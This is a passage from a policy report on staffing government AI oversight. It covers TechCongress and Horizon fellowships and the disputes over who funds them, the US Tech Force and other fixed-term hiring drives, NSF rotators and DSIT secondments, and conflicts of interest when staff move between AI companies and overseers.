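The 2025 class did better, with five of 14 fellows (36%) converting. If every class matched that rate and its members stayed for five years, the total would reach 42. Doubling the intake to 30 at the old rate would produce 70, but TechCongress fell short of its target of 20 in 2026.

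If the funding stopped instead, under the five-year assumption, the 15 fellows would be gone within a year and about 20 former fellows would remain, with four leaving each year after that. Many former fellows who stay in the public sector also work outside Congress, and one at the Commerce Department may contribute more to AI oversight than one in a congressional office with little interest in the subject.

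### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023, the Politico reporter Bordelon (2023) described Horizon's funding in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The initial funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first class of fellows. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

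Some critics objected to the funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and reasoning and is much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that fellows would draw legislators' attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would entrench the leading companies.

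That second worry led to an allegation of conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He thought routing the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the connection.

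Bordelon also printed the replies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and that regulating frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon didn't pursue policy goals, test applicants' beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides.

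Lazzaro's (2023) claim in Fortune that the influence was covert is only partly convincing. Bordelon had found several of the placements on Horizon's own website, although it was harder for the public to see who was paying the fellows.

The concern about selection is better supported. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. That wording later disappeared from Horizon's fellowship page. A funder doesn't need to instruct fellows if it helps choose people who already agree with it. But an office that wants help with dangerous AI capabilities will look for someone who has thought about them, so shared interests alone don't prove improper influence.

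Horizon has since broadened its funding. By November 2023 it had a policy of refusing money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes, and Zwetsloot said it needed to raise funds from many sources. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* finds $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. TechCongress caps each funder at 20% of its budget. Both organizations refuse corporate money, and Horizon also refuses government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

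The filings don't fully settle the issue Skaggs raised. Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts from which donors recommend grants, so readers see the intermediary's name and may never learn the donor's. The programmes are also less separate than they look. In 2023 Horizon and Open Philanthropy both defended themselves by pointing to TechCongress and AAAS as other sponsors of congressional fellows, but Cause IQ lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

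The political complaint has changed. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focuses on limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority for such chips. It is unconfirmed whether the fellow helped shape the bill, and Banks's office didn't respond when the newspaper asked. Horizon replied that host offices direct fellows' work and that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. The newspaper counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

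Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Such hostility could matter as much to a fellowship as any formal rule, because an office can stop hosting fellows by not taking the next one, without cancelling a budget or passing a law.

### Why the expertise leaves with the fellow

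An office may lose its only technologist when a fellowship ends, and Congress has few other staff who could understand the files left behind. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, trace the problem partly to staff cuts in the 1990s. House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996, and the House science committee's staff fell from 92 in 1994 to 51 in 2016. Members also moved staff from Washington to their districts, where they help constituents. Graves and Schuman argue that Congress relies on overworked generalists as a result.

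To keep a fellow after the fellowship ends, an office must take over a salary that someone else used to pay and find a position for the fellow. A House member can employ only 18 permanent staff across Washington and the district, so a technologist may take the place of someone who answers constituents' letters or deals with the press. A member who hears from voters every day about late benefit payments, and almost never about model evaluations, has an obvious reason to choose a caseworker over a technologist.

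A vacancy during a fellowship helps the fellow show the office that they can do ordinary legislative work. When the closest colleague of one fellow in Shorr's study left after two months, the fellow did that person's job until the office found a replacement. One supervisor also expected Congress to hire more technologists as the press paid more attention to technology, because politicians follow the news.

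Fellows also have to want the job. Shorr quotes one who credited success in Congress to being "an activist more than a technologist" and thought that breaking a problem into manageable political steps mattered more than engineering knowledge. The fellows who stay on may therefore be those who enjoy politics, and may not be the strongest engineers.

The fellows' new jobs are often broader than their expertise. One of the 2025 fellows, now an aide to Representative Jan Schakowsky, covers labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications as well as emerging technologies. Committee jobs can be more specialised, and the two fellows who went to committees that year both work mainly on technology. But even on a committee, hiring a fellow doesn't necessarily create a post for a technical expert, so the office can hire a generalist when that person leaves.

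TechCongress's theory is that offices will see how useful a technologist is and start paying for one. The first conversions of fellows to staff, in the offices of Senators Wyden and Brian Schatz, fit that theory. But free fellows may also make permanent hiring seem less urgent, since an office that can get a new one each January has little reason to spend its own money. Both programmes' leaders regard fellowships as a partial answer. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that they are too small to meet the need and that government should have the expertise permanently in-house. Moore made the same point about Congress in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

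Graves and Schuman recommend that Congress create more senior science and technology posts on committees, in members' offices and in its research agencies. Such a post could continue after its first holder leaves, and a fellowship would then be a good way to find a successor.

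## Fixed-term hiring drives for technologists

In a hiring drive, unlike in many fellowships, the government employs and pays the technologists directly, but only for a limited term. US officials call this a "tour of duty". It is meant for engineers who would not choose a civil service career but might work for the government for two years.

For most rank-and-file federal jobs, agencies must rate and rank applicants, a process that takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Hiring drives avoid this by using Schedule A, a list of exceptions for jobs where the usual examination of applicants isn't practicable. The list, set out in eCFR's *Part 213—Excepted Service*, also covers chaplains and lawyers.

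The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, can add jobs to the list, and in 2015 it added digital specialists. OPM's *Smarter IT Delivery Schedule A Hiring Authority* (2015) let agencies hire engineers and product managers without advertising the posts. Each appointment lasted at most a year, and agencies could extend it by up to a year at a time, but none could run past September 2017 unless OPM changed the terms. The recruits could work only on projects that the 2016 budget funded or that OPM had listed, such as Healthcare.gov, the 2020 census and passport applications.

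### From Healthcare.gov to the AI talent surge

The Obama administration started the first of these schemes, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, in 2012. Two permanent teams followed in 2014, after the failed launch of Healthcare.gov showed how badly the government could manage software. 18F, a group inside GSA, built software for other agencies and charged them for it. The US Digital Service, a White House team, sent small groups of engineers to repair troubled systems. The Biden administration added the US Digital Corps, a two-year programme for people early in their careers.

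In October 2023, President Biden ordered a hiring surge for AI specialists and the staff who support them. The jobs ranged from building and testing models to studying AI's effects on society and the legal consequences of its misuse, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings. LawAI counted about 250 hires in the first year, and the government planned to hire 500 more by September 2025.

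Job advertisements show that the surge started from a small base. Brookings found more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI. The number of AI listings rose from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024. About a third of the AI listings used a faster hiring route, compared with 17% of other technical listings.

### The losses of 2025

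Even recruits to permanent federal posts start on probation, usually for one or two years, without the normal rights to notice and appeal. On the day President Trump returned to office in January 2025, OPM asked agencies to list everyone on probation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OPM v. AFGE and Related Litigation* (2025), OPM told agencies on Friday 14 February to dismiss, by the end of Monday, all probationary staff they hadn't identified as "mission-critical", and attached a template letter.

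A federal judge in California ordered six agencies to reinstate dismissed employees, but the Supreme Court suspended the order in April because the nonprofits that had sued hadn't shown they had a right to do so. In September the California court ruled that OPM had no power to direct the dismissals, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), and the government appealed. A favourable ruling after seven months gives little protection to someone on a two-year tour.

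The older teams suffered too. GSA closed 18F in March 2025. The Digital Service became the US DOGE Service and housed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led at first. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that the upheaval removed people who had spent years persuading agencies to try new methods and stopped useful projects, including a free system for filing taxes directly with the government.

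It is harder to say how many of the new AI specialists left. Brookings reports that at least a quarter of the AI-specific listings dated from 2024 onward, so many of the people hired through them would still have been on probation in February 2025. That put recent recruits at risk of dismissal, but the listings don't show how many left, or even how many were hired, since one listing can lead to several hires or none. The 318 listings from 2024 make up only about a fifth of the total, so the quarter must include some posted in 2025 or later, and many people hired through those would not have started when the dismissals began. Brookings calls it "unclear" how much of the new talent the government lost because these people were easier to remove.

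Figures for the wider workforce suggest that dismissals accounted for only some of the departures. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, 19% of probationary employees left during 2025, compared with 15% of all employees. The gap was wider at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI (28% compared with 21%), while at the Interior Department probationary staff were less likely to leave than their colleagues. Nearly four in five of the departing probationary employees resigned or retired, though these would include anyone who quit because they expected to be dismissed. GAO's figures don't count technologists separately, and they don't cover GSA, where 18F was.

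Recent hires on fixed terms were vulnerable to losing their jobs, but at least one group finished its term. The Digital Corps took in 70 fellows in 2024 and had no new class after Trump returned to office, but Robles (2026) reported a graduation in July 2026 in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*.

### The US Tech Force

On 15 December 2025, the administration announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of one to two years. The administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

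Tech Force pay is high for government. Fortune (2025) reported an advertised range of $150,000 to $200,000, though Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) gave a lower starting point of about $130,000. A Digital Corps fellow in Washington started at $86,000.

OPM first named 29 partner companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, and had about 40 by May 2026. The companies offer training and mentoring and promise to consider former participants for jobs. Some also lend engineering managers on leave. Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) noted that this arrangement raised conflict-of-interest questions from the start.

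OPM hoped to have the first 1,000 by the end of March 2026. Records of its progress since then are patchy, partly because officials sometimes counted everyone they had hired and sometimes only those who had started work. The figures below come from Nextgov/FCW, including its *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026), and from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

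| 2026 | Hired | Started work |
|---|---|---|
| May | 180 to 200 | 10 |
| June | No figure | About 60 |
| August | About 300 | No figure |
| November | No figure | About 500 |

The delay came after qualified applicants had been found. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), OPM's director told agencies in early June that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were ready to hire, including Tech Force applicants and graduates of a cybersecurity scholarship. But agencies weren't used to hiring from a central list, and their personnel offices were unsure which rules applied. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, a GSA official, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and he was put on temporary leave over the post.

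Funding may also have slowed hiring, since OPM recruits the candidates but each agency must pay for them from its own budget. LawAI cites the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which also left agencies to hire from a central list of finalists, as a warning. In the program's last ten years, about half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have discouraged them.

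Still, 500 people in eleven months is twice the AI surge's first-year total and about seven times the largest Digital Corps class. But that is only one new engineer for every 40 technology employees who left in 2025, and most of the new engineers are less experienced than the people who left.

### Building software and overseeing AI companies

Most of these recruits came to build or repair government systems. Agencies could use the 2015 authority only for digital services work on approved projects. Tech Force has a broader remit but advertises similar work: using AI, developing applications, modernising data and delivering services online. LawAI observes that the programme seems to focus more on ageing government systems than on the kind of frontier model evaluation that CAISI does. When OPM hired its own first Tech Force fellow, a recent graduate, its director planned to have further recruits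 look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance, among other tasks.

Some of the skills used to build AI systems carry over to overseeing them. Brookings found that contractors worked on 72% of the AI systems agencies had fully deployed in 2025, counting only systems with information on who built them. An engineer who has built such systems can tell when a contractor's test is too easy, and could probably learn to read a developer's safety report critically.

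Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities takes research experience that building government software doesn't provide. The government could therefore fill all 1,000 Tech Force places and still gain very little capacity to oversee AI companies. The 2023 hiring surge met this need better because it also sought people to test models and study their effects, but its 250 recruits were spread across many agencies and kinds of work.

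LawAI suggests adding model evaluation to Tech Force's list of projects, partly because national security testing could help recruitment by offering experience that engineers can't easily get elsewhere. That seems a stronger attraction than most projects now on the list, though new graduates would need to work under experienced evaluators.

### What a tour of duty can achieve

The usual argument for fixed terms is that they speed up hiring, which the record only partly supports. Schedule A lets agencies select candidates faster, but security clearance still takes two to six months or more. Agencies could let people start on interim clearances, but according to LawAI they do so unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied. The AI surge shows that the federal government can recruit a few hundred specialists within a year when the White House makes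 it a priority.

A better argument for fixed-term hiring is that it brings in new methods. An engineer who has recently worked at a technology company knows current tools and has less reason to defend the old system. But technologists whom Brookings interviewed said that successful projects also depended on a supervisor who gave them room to experiment, and White House orders sometimes protected projects. This support matters because fixed-term staff stay for only a few years and, as Brookings puts it, "it is easy enough to wait them out".

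Supporters also hope for a network of alumni who return to government later or help it from outside. For now, Tech Force steers participants towards private companies. OPM plans a job fair for them at the end of their two years, and its director, Scott Kupor, promised them that technology executives would be "clamoring for you", according to MeriTalk. An alumni network might make the next round of recruitment easier, but the programme might equally serve as a subsidised training scheme for the partner companies. It is too early to know, because the first participants are still in post.

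### Why these teams were easy to remove

The administration could close 18F and repurpose the Digital Service without new legislation because Congress had not created either by statute. 18F's funding gave it little protection either, since it depended on fees from other agencies and had no budget line that a legislator would notice disappearing.

The terms of employment are weaker still. Tech Force uses a Schedule A category for fellowships and industry exchanges, according to the National Finance Center's payroll bulletin *GPPA Chapter 11 Changes* (2026). Appointments in this category can't exceed four years. They give no right to another federal job, and agencies can't convert the holder to a different post without competition, according to *Hiring Authority*, the Truman Foundation's guide for agencies that host its scholars.

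A fellow may spend the whole term without ordinary job protection. The White House's April 2025 executive order, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service*, makes the first two years of such "excepted" employment a trial period, or the first year for veterans with hiring preference. Read literally, the two-year trial period covers all of a two-year tour. One route to the usual protections under U.S. Code (2022) requires two years of continuous service and excludes temporary appointments of two years or less, so a fellow on a two-year appointment could not qualify that way.

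The same order requires agencies to certify that keeping an employee past probation is in the public interest. Previously, employees stayed by default, and agencies needed a performance or conduct reason to remove them. A further OPM rule took effect in September 2026 and left dismissed probationary workers with very limited grounds for appeal, according to Legis1.

Long-term protection would matter less if good people had an easy way to stay. The Digital Corps provided one by hiring at a junior grade, GS-9 on the General Schedule (the main federal pay scale), with room for promotion, and aiming to move people into permanent jobs. Tech Force hires many recruits at GS-14, one grade below the top, and doesn't necessarily expect them to stay. The high grade helps it compete with companies, but a fellow who won a permanent post at that level would have only one promotion left.

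Fixed terms make the programme's size depend almost entirely on recruitment. If it hires 500 people a year and each stays for two years, its headcount will settle at 1,000. If a new president stops hiring, the last fellow will leave two years later, halfway through that president's term. The government will then lose what the fellows know about why a system works as it does, or which test a contractor once failed, unless permanent colleagues have learned it.

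Both LawAI and Brookings propose ways to keep more of this expertise. LawAI wants Congress to fund the fellows directly. It also wants the president to let fellows who finish apply for permanent posts without competing against the public, ideally for three years afterwards, so that they could work elsewhere and come back. Brookings puts more emphasis on career technologists, who can pass knowledge from one cohort to the next and need promotion prospects as good as those of other federal specialists. It also recommends "bridge" jobs in policy and oversight teams, where experienced engineers would keep doing technical work while helping to write and enforce rules.

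## Secondments from companies and universities

Experts on secondment keep their jobs at a company or university, while technologists who join a hiring drive give up their jobs for ones that will end within a few years. Secondment suits people who would never resign a tenured post, and it can let a government pay more than its own salary scales allow. The drawback is that everyone expects the expert to return to their employer.

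### The contract

The best-established American law for secondments is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). It lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, and certain nonprofits and research centres, but not from companies. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) reviewed 53 IPA agreements at four agencies.

The home organisation normally remains the employer and keeps paying the person's salary and benefits. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of this cost. A supervisor at the agency directs the work. A secondment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it to four. Either side can end it at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the home organisation.

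Where ownership was an issue, the agreements usually limited how secondees could use data, intellectual property and research during and after the secondment. Secondees go through the same background checks as permanent staff before they see anything sensitive, and many federal ethics laws apply to them. One makes it a crime to take part in a matter that affects the home employer's finances, so a professor on loan generally can't help decide a grant to her own university.

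Experts who come into government on loan owe it no further service after they return home, whereas federal employees who go out on loan must come back and serve for at least as long as they were away. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021), the Defense Department requires officials it lends to companies to serve for twice the length of the exchange, and the Department of Homeland Security asks for three times the length.

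Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, uses similar contracts for its DSIT Fellowship and for the Open-Source AI Fellowship, which Meta funds. Both are secondments despite their names. DSIT's secondees must follow the Civil Service Code.

| | IPA loan | DSIT Fellowship | Open-Source AI Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can lend | Universities, some nonprofits, other governments | UK employers, if the expert belongs to a partner body | UK organisations |
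| Length | Up to two years, extendable to four | A year, at two or three days a week | A year |
| Pay the home employer recovers | All, some or none | Up to the civil service rate for the job | Up to £85,000 a year |

### Rotators at the National Science Foundation

People on IPA loans made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at the four agencies GAO reviewed in 2022, but they averaged about 12% at the National Science Foundation (NSF) from 2008 to 2017, according to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018). Their number at NSF stayed between 162 and 190 over that period. These staff, whom NSF calls rotators, come mainly from universities. Most do the same work as permanent programme directors, who manage the review of research proposals and recommend which ones to fund.

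Loans let NSF compete for people it couldn't otherwise afford, because rotators keep their home salaries and the federal cap doesn't apply. In 2017, 63 of the 162 rotators earned more than $187,000, the maximum for senior civil servants, and their average salary was about $224,000. More than half of these 63 worked in the computing and engineering directorates, where an AI office would also look for staff. (NSF takes on a smaller group of visitors as temporary federal employees, and the cap does apply to them.)

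The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) drew attention to the cost of borrowing staff, known as rotators. In testimony, the office said each rotator cost over $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee. NSF had also compensated rotators for consulting income they gave up. In 2017 it stopped doing so and began requiring home institutions to cover 10% of rotators' salary and benefits unless they obtained a waiver.

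*Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022) found that by 2019 NSF's rotators cost less than comparable permanent staff. This was partly because permanent staff had become more expensive. The comparison covered only salary and benefits, not living allowances or research trips. GAO's figures suggest that these and other extras had averaged about $5 million a year, so rotators may still have been more expensive overall.

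It is much less clear whether rotators improved NSF's decisions. GAO found in 2018 that NSF hadn't fully evaluated their contribution, partly because they work alongside permanent staff on the same tasks. NSF responded with Freyman's study, which mainly counts where rotators came from. For example, the number of states with no rotator at NSF fell from 11 to 6 between 2016 and 2020. NSF therefore drew on a wider pool of people, but that isn't evidence that it funded better research.

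Rotators also ran much of the agency. In October 2024 they held six of the eight assistant director posts and half of the 36 division director posts, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). Twenty-seven rotators directly supervised 197 people and indirectly supervised another 827, or 41% of the workforce.

This broke federal guidance. OPM had stated in 2022 that people on loan may lead projects but may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees, because doing so creates a conflict of interest. OPM repeated this to NSF in September 2024. Over the next three months, NSF advertised two more supervisory posts open to rotators.

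In May 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) told staff that it would cut its temporary workforce from 368 to about 70 and would not renew appointments when they ran out, according to its *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025). It planned to keep temporary posts that supported the president's priorities, including AI. It moved rotators out of supervisory jobs. Zhang (2026) reported in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* that, a year later, career employees headed seven of the eight directorates and the eighth post was vacant.

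All seven new heads had been deputy assistant directors, with between five and more than twenty years at the agency. When rotators held most of the top posts, permanent employees held all seven deputy assistant director posts and 27 of the 28 deputy division director posts. Pairing rotators with permanent deputies is probably why NSF could replace its borrowed leaders from within. But it couldn't make up for the wider cuts. NSF had about 1,300 staff in early 2026, which its chief management officer called too few, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations*.

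### American exchanges with companies

Because the IPA excludes companies, Congress created the Information Technology Exchange Program in 2002 to let agencies and companies swap IT staff, but four years later nobody had taken part.

The timetable was one reason. OPM did not issue the rules until September 2005, and agencies' authority to begin exchanges expired in December 2007, according to GAO's *Status and Challenges of Employee Exchange Program*. That left agencies a little over two of the original five years, and each first had to write a plan. By December 2006, seven had drafted plans and OPM had approved three, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers to push for public-private swapping of tech workers* (2006). OPM had also neglected to tell Congress that no exchanges had happened.

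An IPA loan is simpler to arrange because it needs one agreement between two employers, and agencies often borrow people they already work with. Agencies made 3,996 such agreements in the five years to 1988, or about 800 a year, according to GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989).

Even simple loans can be hard to arrange. Officials told GAO in 2022 that few of their colleagues had heard of the IPA scheme and that employers are reluctant to lose good people for years. Some candidates turned down offers because of legal restrictions on their later work. These problems probably affect companies more than universities, since an engineer's absence can delay a product and the company may later want to sell to the agency.

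The Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) has kept trying to exchange staff with companies. Congress authorised its Public-Private Talent Exchange in the defence act for 2017, and the department began implementing it in July 2018, according to the Department of Defense's *Information Paper* (2025). A second exchange, for cyber and IT staff, will merge into the first when its own authority expires, according to the Department of War's *Cyber Workforce Rotation Programs*.

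Former officials generally may not try to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a matter they worked on. In the defence act for 2026, Congress exempted people who took part in the talent exchange from this rule. The Department of War's *Public-Private Talent Exchange (PPTE)* (2026) presents the old rule as a career risk that kept experts away.

The change makes sense for an engineer who helps the military adopt new tools, but it would be hard to defend in an AI testing office. An engineer there could test a company's model, return to that company and then dispute the results with former colleagues at the office.

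### DSIT's part-time experts

DSIT advertised 33 placements for the fellowship year that began in autumn 2026, eight of them in AI. The previous year's fellows worked two or three days a week, according to DSIT (2025). If the new fellows worked the same number of days, filling every placement would give the department the equivalent of 13 to 20 full-time staff.

Part-time work widens the choice of candidates, since a professor can keep teaching and running a laboratory. Applicants don't have to be British citizens, but they need a link to one of nine partner bodies, which include the Royal Society and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. Fellows and their host teams design the placement together, starting from the advertised job.

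Most of the AI placements concern policy, such as copyright or the effect of AI on jobs. The one closest to oversight is for a "Frontier AI Fellow", who would advise the Government Office for Science on what current models can do and help it prepare for the risks. The fellow would need enough expertise for informed scrutiny but might not test models.

Two earlier fellows did work closer to regulation. Andy Harrison of the defence technology company QinetiQ joined the team that makes data protection policy. Asiya Khan, from the University of Plymouth, analysed AI risks for DSIT and moved to AISI in a reorganisation. Her projects included quantitative methods for estimating harm from AI and a framework for recording risks from autonomous robots. Her secondment is a documented case of a university, rather than a company, lending an expert to an AI overseer.

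### The fellowship that Meta paid for

Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to fund the Open-Source AI Fellowship. The fellows work in a DSIT team that builds AI tools for government. The institute reimburses their employers for salaries up to £85,000, according to its *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025).

Meta funded the fellowships, but apparently none of the fellows came from the company. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) names five fellows, four of them academics and the fifth a data scientist at the Turing Institute itself. Their salaries would use at most £425,000 of the roughly £726,000 grant.

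The fellows build tools, including AI systems that handle sensitive documents offline and image analysis tools that help councils prioritise repairs. In *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the UK government said it planned to publish all the tools as open source. Publication largely avoids ownership disputes, because other departments can reuse the code without asking the fellow's employer.

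The same announcement gave Meta's Llama as an example of the models fellows would use. Meta may therefore gain users in government, and civil servants may become more comfortable with its products. But the fellows have no power over Meta, and their year in government adds little to Britain's capacity to oversee the company.

### Loans from AI companies to their overseers

None of these schemes has a documented case of a frontier AI company lending an employee to a body that oversees it. Such cases are hard to find elsewhere too, and the arrangements that look most similar do not fit that description.

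Some of the US Tech Force's partner companies lend it managers, but mainly for work on the government's own software. Anthropic is helping DSIT build an assistant for job-seekers, which makes it a supplier. Companies also let AISI and CAISI test their models, but this does not place any of their employees under the government's direction. People who resign from an AI company to join a government institute are ordinary recruits rather than secondees, even if they later go back.

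US law explains part of this gap. Agencies can't use the IPA to borrow staff from companies. Even under another scheme, ethics law would generally keep secondees away from decisions that affect their employer's finances. An engineer on loan from one AI company could therefore examine only its rivals' models, and those rivals would have good reason to object to a competitor's employee seeing their confidential results.

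Other overseers borrow staff from the fields they oversee. In May 2026, NSF's inspector general, whose office investigates NSF's programmes, advertised for a rotator (a temporary secondee). The post carried no supervisory duties and paid between $174,922 and $209,600, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Program Director (IPA) Job in Alexandria, VA* (2026). The office can borrow from any of hundreds of universities and keep the rotator off cases involving their home university. But an AI office borrowing from frontier companies would have only a handful to choose from, and nearly every important case would involve the secondee's employer or a direct competitor.

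A company secondee could still do limited work, such as teaching staff how developers train models or reviewing test designs before any company's results depend on them. For most other work, a university academic is a safer choice, provided they have no contract with the company being examined.

### Loans between public bodies

Governments can avoid commercial conflicts of interest by borrowing staff from each other. The European Commission takes officials from member states as "seconded national experts". The home government continues to employ and pay them, the Commission adds an allowance, and the secondment normally ends within four years. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, so it can take on staff this way.

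These experts have no company to protect, although their governments may favour a national AI developer. They also take what they learn back to another public body, which for an AI specialist could be a national authority that has to enforce the AI Act. The public sector therefore keeps knowledge that it might lose if the expert returned to a company. But the loan doesn't increase the number of specialists in government, and an authority with only two AI engineers will be slow to lend one.

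American agencies are also reluctant to lend staff. Those in GAO's 2022 review rarely sent anyone out on an IPA loan, partly because they couldn't spare an employee for several years. Shorter loans may be easier to agree on. Under a 2022 law, federal cybersecurity staff can volunteer to spend six to twelve months at another agency and bring back what they learn, although the programme is due to end in June 2027, according to GAO.

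### What a one-year loan costs

NSF's published figures allow a rough comparison between a loan and a permanent hire. In 2017 its 162 rotators cost $39.1 million, or about $241,000 each, including allowances and travel. If the inspector general's gap of $36,000 still applied, a comparable permanent employee would have cost about $205,000. (The gap dates from 2012, so this is approximate.)

Suppose an agency needs someone for four years and every newcomer takes three months to become useful. The assumed three months is somewhat longer than congressional fellows usually needed before they took on real responsibility.

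| How the agency fills the post | Cost over four years | Useful months | Cost per useful month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four one-year loans | $964,000 | 36 | $26,800 |
| Two two-year loans | $964,000 | 42 | $23,000 |
| One permanent employee | $820,000 | 45 | $18,200 |

The one-year secondments cost 47% more per useful month than the permanent employee. Even if rotators cost the same as permanent staff, the difference would be 25%, because the agency would pay for the learning period four times instead of once. Administration adds little to the cost. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General, three full-time and three part-time employees handled the paperwork for about 220 rotators a year.

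A loan is cheaper when the need is short. An agency that wants one study of how to test a new kind of model can pay $241,000 for a one-year loan, whereas it would have to find other work for a permanent employee after the study. This advantage disappears after about 14 months, when the permanent employee's pay would equal the cost of the one-year loan.

The calculation also assumes that the agency could find a permanent employee at the federal salary. The 63 rotators who earned more than the senior civil service maximum would probably have had to take a pay cut to become permanent employees. Strong AI researchers are likely to earn more than the maximum too, so an agency may have to borrow an expert or go without one.

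### What the secondee leaves behind

Contacts are the easiest thing for an agency to keep when a secondee leaves. An NSF official quoted by Go Government (2022) described rotators as a bridge to the scientific community, because their relationships with NSF staff continue after they leave. An AI office could use such contacts to know which professor to call when a company makes a doubtful claim, but it would still need someone who can recognise that the claim is doubtful.

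Secondees' tools and methods can outlast the secondment if someone maintains them. Anyone can download the code from the Open-Source AI Fellowship, for instance, but a department that relies on it will need an engineer to fix faults and replace outdated models. Tests for frontier models go out of date even faster, because a task that was difficult for one generation may be easy for the next. If a secondee leaves only a finished test, the office can use it for perhaps a year.

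The most valuable lasting benefit of secondments would be better-trained permanent staff, but the evidence for this benefit is the weakest. None of the four agencies in GAO's 2022 review formally evaluated secondees' performance as it would for permanent staff, and the law didn't require it to. NSF had used secondees, whom it calls rotators, for decades without fully evaluating their contribution. Permanent staff may well have learned a great deal from secondees, but the audits don't measure it.

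In at least one placement, DSIT explicitly wants an AI engineer for the government's open data site to "leave a durable capability within the team". An AI office could include a stricter requirement in every loan agreement by naming a permanent employee who must be able to run and modify the secondee's tests alone before the loan ends.

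## Conflicts of interest when overseers come from AI companies

Hiring an engineer who has resigned from an AI company avoids the main problem with a secondment, which is that the engineer still works for the company while serving in a government testing office. But an engineer who has resigned may still own shares in the company, have close friends there and hope to go back. A government that refuses to hire such people will struggle to staff the office, because frontier models are expensive to build and few people outside the companies have worked on one.

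Britain and the United States have both hired from industry. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at CAISI, whose technical staff are widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also used to work at OpenAI. People also move from government to AI companies. Willison (2026) noted that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, had advised then British prime minister Boris Johnson on AI, science and technology policy.

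### Two predictions about the revolving door

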